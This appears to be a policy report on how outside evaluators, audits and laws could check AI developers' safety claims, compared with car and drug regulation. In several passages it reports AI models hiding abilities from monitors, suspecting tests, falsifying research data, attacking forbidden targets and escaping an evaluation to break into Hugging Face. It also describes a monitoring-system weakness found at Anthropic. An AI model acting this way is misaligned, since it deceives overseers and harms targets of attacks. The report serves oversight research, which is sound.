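A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, hide an ability, or behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could hide an ability without its monitors noticing. AISI does not yet know how far the last possibility, that the model thinks nothing is real, explains Astra's simulated attacks. That explanation would not be entirely reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

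### What a road test for AI would involve

The closest equivalent of a car's road test is to examine what models do for real customers. OpenAI approximated this by replaying past tasks, much as the West Virginia researchers built a laboratory cycle from a recorded drive. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model write that turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of any software the new model called. An AI judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

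Astra received 34 serious flags in the replay, or 0.063 per cent of tasks. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the replay and supplied the monitor that flagged misbehaviour. An outsider would need OpenAI's logs to repeat the replay. AISI says it has studied how people use AI agents by analysing 177,000 tools built for the agents. That analysis shows what tasks agents perform but not how often they misbehave.

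Incident records need less cooperation from developers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its evaluations. Such incidents show what models do outside a simulation, and AISI based its supply-chain test on real incidents. But the records include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs to compare them with.

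Public incident databases are also noisy, and a rising count of entries may partly reflect rising press coverage. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, has a machine-written summary and covers the launch of a model that had not yet caused any reported harm.

A tester could also buy ordinary access and give a model unannounced tasks that look like a customer's. This would check the product with its safeguards on, not what the model can do without them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. That may well be right, but stricter safeguards don't help if someone steals the model or gets around them.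 Testers also need to be careful, because during another AISI exercise with live internet access, agents acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI noted that the instructions had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

Even a well-run road test for AI would lack several things that make the car version enforceable:

- **A unit.** Grams per kilometre mean the same in California and Brussels. AI results come as percentages of games, hours of human work or shares of runs with an attack, and nobody can convert one into another.
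- **A limit.** European cars must stay under a number. OpenAI's Critical level is a description in words, so someone must judge whether a simulated network counts as "well-protected".
- **A stable product.** Within four weeks of publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI had extended it to two more models and a new agent product. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale before AISI published its December results.
- **A fixed amount of effort.** A car's emissions do not depend on how much the tester spends. In a 32-step simulated attack, AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to the largest budgets it tried.

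Tests also become outdated faster. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI called the results a minimum because the model might have done better with a better harness or a bigger budget.

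### How far retesting carries over

Independent retesting works well for claims that a model can do something, because the claim is true if an outsider gets the model to do it once without cheating. It works less well for claims that a model cannot do something, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used a poor harness or stopped too soon.

This lends some support to the developers' argument that outsiders under-elicit models, meaning they fail to bring out the models' full ability. OpenAI's July experiment is good evidence for it, since changing two settings nearly tripled the same model's score on the same games. ARC Prize published results from both harnesses, which suggests that the testers accepted this. However, OpenAI chose to publicise a test on which a higher score was good for business. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient for the developer,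 who has less reason to correct an outsider who gets one.

A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should use the highest score that either the developer or an independent tester obtains, excluding scores that came from cheating or from a harness fitted to the test. Developers would have to give testers the settings that work best, as EU law requires car makers to give the Commission the settings it needs to repeat a test. OpenAI has done some of this voluntarily by giving METR a guide to its own harness. A common harness like ARC Prize's is still better for comparing models.

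Retests of AI models have an advantage over retests of cars because it is practical to repeat them thousands of times. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, a tester would have had about an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. Repeating a test this often can reveal rare behaviour, provided that the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

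That condition is hardest to meet for claims about how a model behaves. AISI's runs refute any claim that Astra never attacks forbidden targets under test conditions, but they don't show how often it would do so for a customer. Runs without such attacks would be even less informative about customer use, because Astra shows signs of suspecting a test in up to half of its runs with one outside evaluator. To learn how often the attacks happen in practice, testers need records of the model's real use, and developers hold most of those.

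## Outside access to AI developers' evaluation records

Anyone can retest an AI model that is on sale, but a retest does not show how the developer got its own figure or what the model did inside the company before release. An outsider needs the developer's records to learn that, much as an FDA reviewer needs the data on each patient.

### The raw data of an AI evaluation

An evaluation leaves records at every step. The developer writes the tasks and prompts, and builds or picks a harness. As the model works, the harness logs a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their results. A scoring rule marks each transcript as a pass or a fail, and the system card reports the share of passes.

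| AI record | Closest record in a drug application | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Case report forms for each patient | Rescore attempts; look for cheating and test recognition |
| Prompts and task files | Trial protocol | See exactly what the model had to do |
| Harness code, settings and budget | Partly the protocol, which fixes the treatment and dose | Judge whether the test brought out the model's full ability |
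| Scoring rules and programs | Endpoint definitions and analysis programs | Recalculate the result |
| Crashed, refused and discarded attempts | Records of patients who left the trial | See whether the way of counting them changed the result |
| Evaluations the developer ran but left out of the system card | Reports on all studies | Find unfavourable results |
| Versions of the model saved during training | None | Look for behaviour that later training hid |
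| Plan written before the test | Protocol and statistical analysis plan | Separate planned analyses from ones chosen afterwards |

An evaluation harness writes transcripts automatically, so unlike drug trial records, they don't depend on staff filling in forms. A checker who has the model and the harness can also rerun the test, which nobody can do with a drug trial. Unreported evaluations are harder to find. Someone looking for unreported drug trials can search public registries, but the substitute for AI would be compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power so that an auditor can spot a large undisclosed run. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically challenging and expect less thorough audits to take the developer's word.

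In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model succeeds at a hacking task more than 5 per cent of the time. It makes 200 attempts and reports 8 successes, or 4 per cent. The transcripts show that the test harness crashed in 50 attempts, which the developer counted as failures. Excluding them, the rate is 8 out of 150, or 5.3 per cent. In another 30 attempts the model declined to try, and excluding those too, the rate is 8 out of 120, or 6.7 per cent. A developer testing for a dangerous ability gains by counting attempts that had no chance of success, whereas a drug sponsor gains by leaving out patients who did badly. An evaluator could rerun the 50 crashed attempts, and a plan written before the test would show how the developer had meant to count refusals.

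Versions of a model saved during training have no counterpart in drug regulation, because a drug normally stays the same throughout its main trials, while training keeps changing a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, reports that as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model can also keep a bad tendency but stop showing it in its written reasoning, so the finished version may appear not to have it. The developer's own tests may miss this. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental version of its Opus model, although that version was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

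### Four levels of access

Access beyond the public product was still rare in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government testers had received chains of thought and internal documents. Developers often changed a system without letting outsiders retest it, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. The paper uses four assurance levels to describe what deeper access would add.

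| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, some internal information | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
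| 3 | Years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, any employee | Sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 is the closest to an FDA statistical review. Its auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations and can catch a company that reported only its favourable results. In January 2026 the paper projected that level 2 would be practical by the middle of the year and level 3 by early 2027 at best. It describes its cost figures as loose estimates.

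### Two early inspections

The non-profit evaluator METR carried out the first inspection inside a frontier developer in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have had great difficulty noticing this. No test of the public product would have revealed it, because customers never interact with the monitoring system.

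The second inspection followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices examining its internal records of the incident. OpenAI supplied datasets that included the agents' transcripts. The evaluators asked how the company had compiled them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first.

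From these records they concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored them worked. Hugging Face could examine the intrusion from its own side, and an outside tester could see whether a similar model attacks a simulated target, but neither could read what these agents wrote during the intrusion. The finding also gave OpenAI something specific to look for in training, since a model that studies its scorer may do so on tasks unrelated to hacking.

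The evaluators could not query the model involved, so they could not change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changed. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, like a drug-trial inspector who has the case report forms but not the hospital charts. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of the motive is therefore a plausible reading of what the agents under study wrote, but they could not test it, and a model's written reasoning can leave things out.

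### What developers promised and what OpenAI signed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) followed on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. It asked for five things:

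- evaluators who are independent of the developer and keep editorial control;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements;
- open publication of methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited in time and purpose, and direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including secure funding after an unflattering report;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

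Charnock and colleagues published their paper three days later. Four of its eight authors had also worked on the January paper, and some of them signed the letter, so agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups. Some signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from the access and funding requested in the letter.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares the GovAI paper's recommendations on its seven design questions with OpenAI's arrangements.

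| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a separate task for each assessor |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Model versions, source code, training data and some staff, depending on the task |
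| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months, in Apollo Research's case |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes | In pilots agreed beforehand |
| What terms apply? | Written terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Protocols on security, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, among others |
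| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo; other assessors also publish findings |
| Where do serious concerns go? | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body | A protocol on oversight and dispute resolution |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. If Apollo started when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months there will end around March 2027. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can sample saved versions of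 the model, training transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Testing Apollo's third claim, about internal use, requires the records. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempt at subversion. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt, Apollo would have had about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so the true rate is probably lower. But a rate just below that would still mean almost 1,000 attempts in a million transcripts. Apollo will also need OpenAI's monitoring records, which cover many more transcripts, and some way to judge how much the monitors miss.

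The terms give assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work itself, but argued that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge.

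OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works least well where staff know something that is not in the files, as they did at Ranbaxy.

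### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that the dismissals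 would make other staff afraid to work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring. It did not publish what the three had shared or with whom. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal the case involved confidential information given to an outside safety organisation.

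The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets and to keep the details private. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR six weeks later suggests that it did not, but the agreement is little evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

The dispute may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious choice is to say little. Evaluators also need the people who made the records to explain them, as METR and Redwood found when they had to ask how OpenAI had built its datasets. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and an independent person to decide disputed cases, would protect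 employees and the company's secrets better than judgements made afterwards.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI chose its four assessors. In Gujarat, auditors became far more accurate when plants could no longer choose and pay them. AI evaluators have a further reason to please the developer, because they need access as well as money. Even a developer that pays nobody can invite someone else next time if it dislikes a report.

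The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would bar evaluators from other significant business with the developer and from payment that depends on the findings. The first rule can be hard to apply to a firm like Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like a contract for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a firm that writes mainly for the developer's own researchers is closer to a consultant than to an inspector.

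If every developer paid into a common fund that assigned and paid the evaluators, no single company could cut off an evaluator's income. A company could still refuse entry, so developers would also need a duty to admit any evaluator the fund sends.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators under a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would have government-approved standards and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation discourages leniency, but only if someone sometimes repeats the evaluators' work, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat. Strict entry requirements could also shrink the already small field of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators at level 2 to have varied sources of income, and at level 3 would bar the audited company from paying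 them.

Insurers could also push for accurate audits, since an insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents loses money if it relies on a flattering one. But some insurers already exclude harm from AI, and those that cover it pay only up to the policy limit, so their incentive is weakest for the largest disasters.

### Objections to opening the records

Developers worry first about trade secrets, since an evaluator inside the building may overhear plans or see code unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and in American patent cases experts read a rival's source code on secured computers without taking copies. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. An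 evaluator under a similar rule might be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor. On-site work is also safer in some ways than remote access, which requires the developer to send credentials over the internet. These are strong arguments against refusing supervised access.

Legal exposure is a more awkward problem, because an evaluator's notes can become evidence. A court ordered Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, developers that admit evaluators take on a legal risk that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would badly weaken the assessments, because companies could block the reports with the worst findings, and the published ones would give too favorable a picture. The EMA's pilot does not allow such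 withdrawals.

Some records, such as transcripts of tests on biological weapons, may contain instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and a confidentiality agreement cannot undo a leak. The usual practice is to publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, where appropriate, a regulator. Readers of the summary then have to trust the evaluator about the most serious risks, so the evaluator's independence matters most for these tests. Government institutes whose staff have security clearance are probably the best choice to review these records.

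Publishing an old trial's data does not change how future patients respond to a drug, but a model trained on published tasks and answers may score better without being more capable. This problem, called contamination, can also occur if a developer watches an evaluator's private tests and trains on them. OpenMined, which builds software for private data analysis, has tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but so far only on small systems outside normal use. Contamination is a good reason to withhold test materials from the public, but not to keep an evaluator from reading them on the developer's premises.

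The last objection is that outside review would be too slow. An FDA review takes six to ten months, and by then a developer might have replaced the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine saved versions while training continues, so that their work need not delay a release. Evaluators who already know the systems and have contracts in place could also start an incident investigation sooner. The burden falls more heavily on evaluators, who have few qualified people and may have to drop other tests. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For developers, preventing one such incident may therefore make up for the burden of many inspections, though nobody yet knows how many incidents inspections would prevent.

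### Access by invitation

Access to raw data is technically as feasible for AI as for drugs, and in some respects works better. Transcripts of a model's attempts are more detailed than patient files, and evaluators can rescore them, rerun doubtful attempts and search for cheating. The METR inspections also found things that no customer could have found. Records are least useful for detecting what they omit, such as an undisclosed evaluation or a motive the model did not write down. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which remains a problem unless evaluators can see records of real use as well as tests.

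AI developers have no equivalent of drug companies' obligation to hand over their data, which the FDA can enforce by withholding approval. They decide which records an evaluator sees, and in OpenAI's programme the company also decides which employees the evaluator may approach without asking. Favourable findings from all four assessors would therefore have the same weakness as evidence from the ten drug trials whose sponsors agreed to share data. Laws that require audits could change this, but only if they also specify which records auditors must see.

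A retest alone can't settle a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold, so a modest first step would be a fixed list of records that evaluators can request for any such claim. The list should include the test plan, the harness, every attempt and the computing used. If a developer withholds a requested item without a good reason, the evaluator's report should treat the claim as unproven. Financial auditors already work this way when a client withholds evidence. Developers could adopt the rule without new technology, though most probably won't until a regulator or a large customer insists.

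## Legal duties and penalties for AI developers' claims

The AI developers that admitted outside evaluators in 2026 did so voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws governing what developers report. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it has checked the evidence, but none of these laws gives an authority that power over AI models. The American fines are also very small compared with the largest developers' revenue.

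### Three state laws on one pattern

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

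The Act also prohibits developers of frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks either. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers added that exemption before the bill passed and reduced the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The enacted maximum is $1 million per violation.

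Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes control. A developer that exaggerates its model's mathematics score therefore doesn't break this rule. The clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no fine under that clause.

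A real case could be hard, as OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra shows. The announcement left out the UK AI Security Institute's unfavourable results on forbidden targets, and a prosecutor could call that omission misleading. OpenAI could answer that its own figure was accurate, that its system card included the institute's result, and that simulated attacks on software projects do not meet the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

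Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Act gives the state no power to demand transcripts or run its own tests, so reports from insiders are very important. Developers may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, which would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers.

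New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. It requires a transparency report for each new model and bans false or misleading statements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An amendment reduced the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Illinois adopted its own version in July 2026 with the same maximum fines.

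### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is stricter about what developers tell the regulator than about what they tell the public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against misuse, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation. The European Commission can demand that documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

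A developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses it access to a model for testing, faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It can't block a model before release, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

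The Act does not require developers to publish their safety results. A voluntary Code of Practice explains some of the Act's requirements in more detail. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test the model. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that do not sign must show it in other ways.

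| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers publish safety claims? | No; they document them for the Commission | Yes, in summary | Yes | Yes, in summary |
| Is a false claim an offence? | Yes, if made to the Commission in answer to a request | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, on catastrophic risk |
| What can the authority see or test? | Documents, the model and its source code | Risk summaries and incident reports | Risk summaries and incident reports | Risk summaries, incident reports and a redacted audit |
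| Must an outsider audit the developer? | Not under the Act; the Code expects outside tests | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Can the authority block a release? | Only afterwards, by restriction or recall | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

Only state attorneys general can seek the American fines. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though California lets employees sue over retaliation.

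### Compulsory audits, and who may carry them out

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material at the developer's offices. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

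These rules address some of the problems that outside evaluators faced in 2026, mainly by making access a legal right. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did when their auditors' readings were unreliable. No one is required to repeat the auditor's work, and state officials get only the redacted report, so they see less than the auditor they are relying on. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly the duty to follow its own framework, and so could honestly approve a company that faithfully followed a weak one.

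In September 2026, California decided to regulate auditors of AI systems without requiring developers to use them. Senate Bill 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for removing organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers a modest reason to pay for one.

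Assembly Bill 1405, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Losing registration could end an auditor's business in California, but the agency can act on a lenient audit only if someone notices it. Neither law provides for random backchecks.

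### Consumer law, securities law and the White House accord

Older laws cover claims that the AI statutes leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims to customers, including inflated scores for ordinary abilities such as coding. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company later breaks that order. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone made a false claim.

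Securities law bans material falsehoods told to investors knowingly or recklessly, and it applies to private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. Investors can sue for their losses, so this is one of the few legal routes that doesn't depend on a government lawyer. A false safety claim is material only if it would have affected a reasonable investor's decision, and investors may care little about a risk that falls on other people.

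The day before the Reuters report, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. According to AP, the companies agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. A company that publicly promised an auditor and never hired one might face a deception case, but only if the FTC chose to bring one.

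### Fines against the gain from a false claim

California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and at that rate a company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For a developer only just large enough for the rule to apply, with revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

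Lying is profitable on average if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year misstates a dangerous-capability result so that it can release a model a month sooner. If the new model raises that month's revenue by 5 per cent, or $271 million, and a quarter of this is profit, the lie is worth about $68 million. These figures are illustrative, and the table is calculated on the assumption that the company keeps the gain when caught.

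| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1m | No chance is high enough |
| First violations in all three states | $3m | No chance is high enough |
| New York's original maximum for a repeat violation | $30m | No chance is high enough |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.95bn | 3.5% |
| EU, if the actual fine is 7% of the maximum | $137m | 50% |

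The 7 per cent in the last row is roughly the share of the maximum civil penalty that Volkswagen paid. EU fines are based on the previous year's turnover, which will be lower for a company growing this fast. If that turnover were a third of $65 billion, the chance in the fourth row would have to be about 10 per cent. Prosecutors could also count one deception as several violations, but California would need 68 of them at the full rate just to cancel the gain. Losing customers' trust may deter developers more than any state fine, but they would lose it only after someone exposed the lie.

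AI developers have no enforcement record to compare with the car makers'. New York's and Illinois's duties had not begun by December 2026, so nobody could have broken them, but California's had applied since January. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher listed several alleged breaches of company frameworks in spring 2026 and complained that no one was making the companies comply. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors these promises, and no court has tested its allegations.

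### Claims too vague to be false

Gallagher's examples also show that an authority could enforce a promise that sets a measurable limit. In August 2025 the developer xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but a judge could at least compare the result with the limit.

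OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was harder to settle. The company classed the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and critics said its framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Before the release, nobody outside the company had the authority to decide what the wording meant.

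SB 53 makes it an offence for developers to break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, much thinner than its existing safety policy, that defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. She concludes that an auditor would probably find the company compliant because the document was easy to satisfy. She is criticising the company and does not give its reasons.

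Precise commitments also create a temptation to understate what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's earlier policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting them could have required a costly slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Volkswagen's engineers faced a similar problem when they could not meet the American limit with a car they could sell. A firm threshold therefore needs independent checks of the measurements compared against it.

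Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts. Dean Ball, a policy writer she quotes as a critic, thinks the technology changes too quickly for officials to define good standards. A regulator could meet part of his objection by specifying what a claim must include without setting a threshold. A developer might have to state the version it tested, the harness, the number of attempts, the crashes and refusals, and how it counted cheating. Claims in this form, such as "The model succeeded in 8 of 200 attempts", can be false even if the company believes them, which is usually not true of "We consider the risk acceptable".

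### The dispute over approval before release

Some researchers and companies want a regulator that could refuse a model, as the FDA can refuse a drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a rule that requires a company to test its product and lets the regulator use the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The power to refuse makes the tests thorough, because a company that has to convince a regulator more cautious than itself tests more and follows the regulator's methods. Drug companies also protect their standing with the FDA because their future profits depend on new products. AI developers release new models several times a year, so they would have much the same reason to stay on good terms with an approval agency.

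Carpenter and Ezell then set out what has made this work for drugs, and where AI differs.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can identify | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can retrain or build into new software |
| Known companies | Sponsors register before testing on people | A few large developers now; cheaper training could add many more |
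| Tests of known harms | Long-established measures of liver damage, for example | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests the regulator can see | Regulators and hospitals know about trials | Developers can test in private |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers and prescribers exclude most of them | Thieves can copy a model, and foreign developers can release their own |

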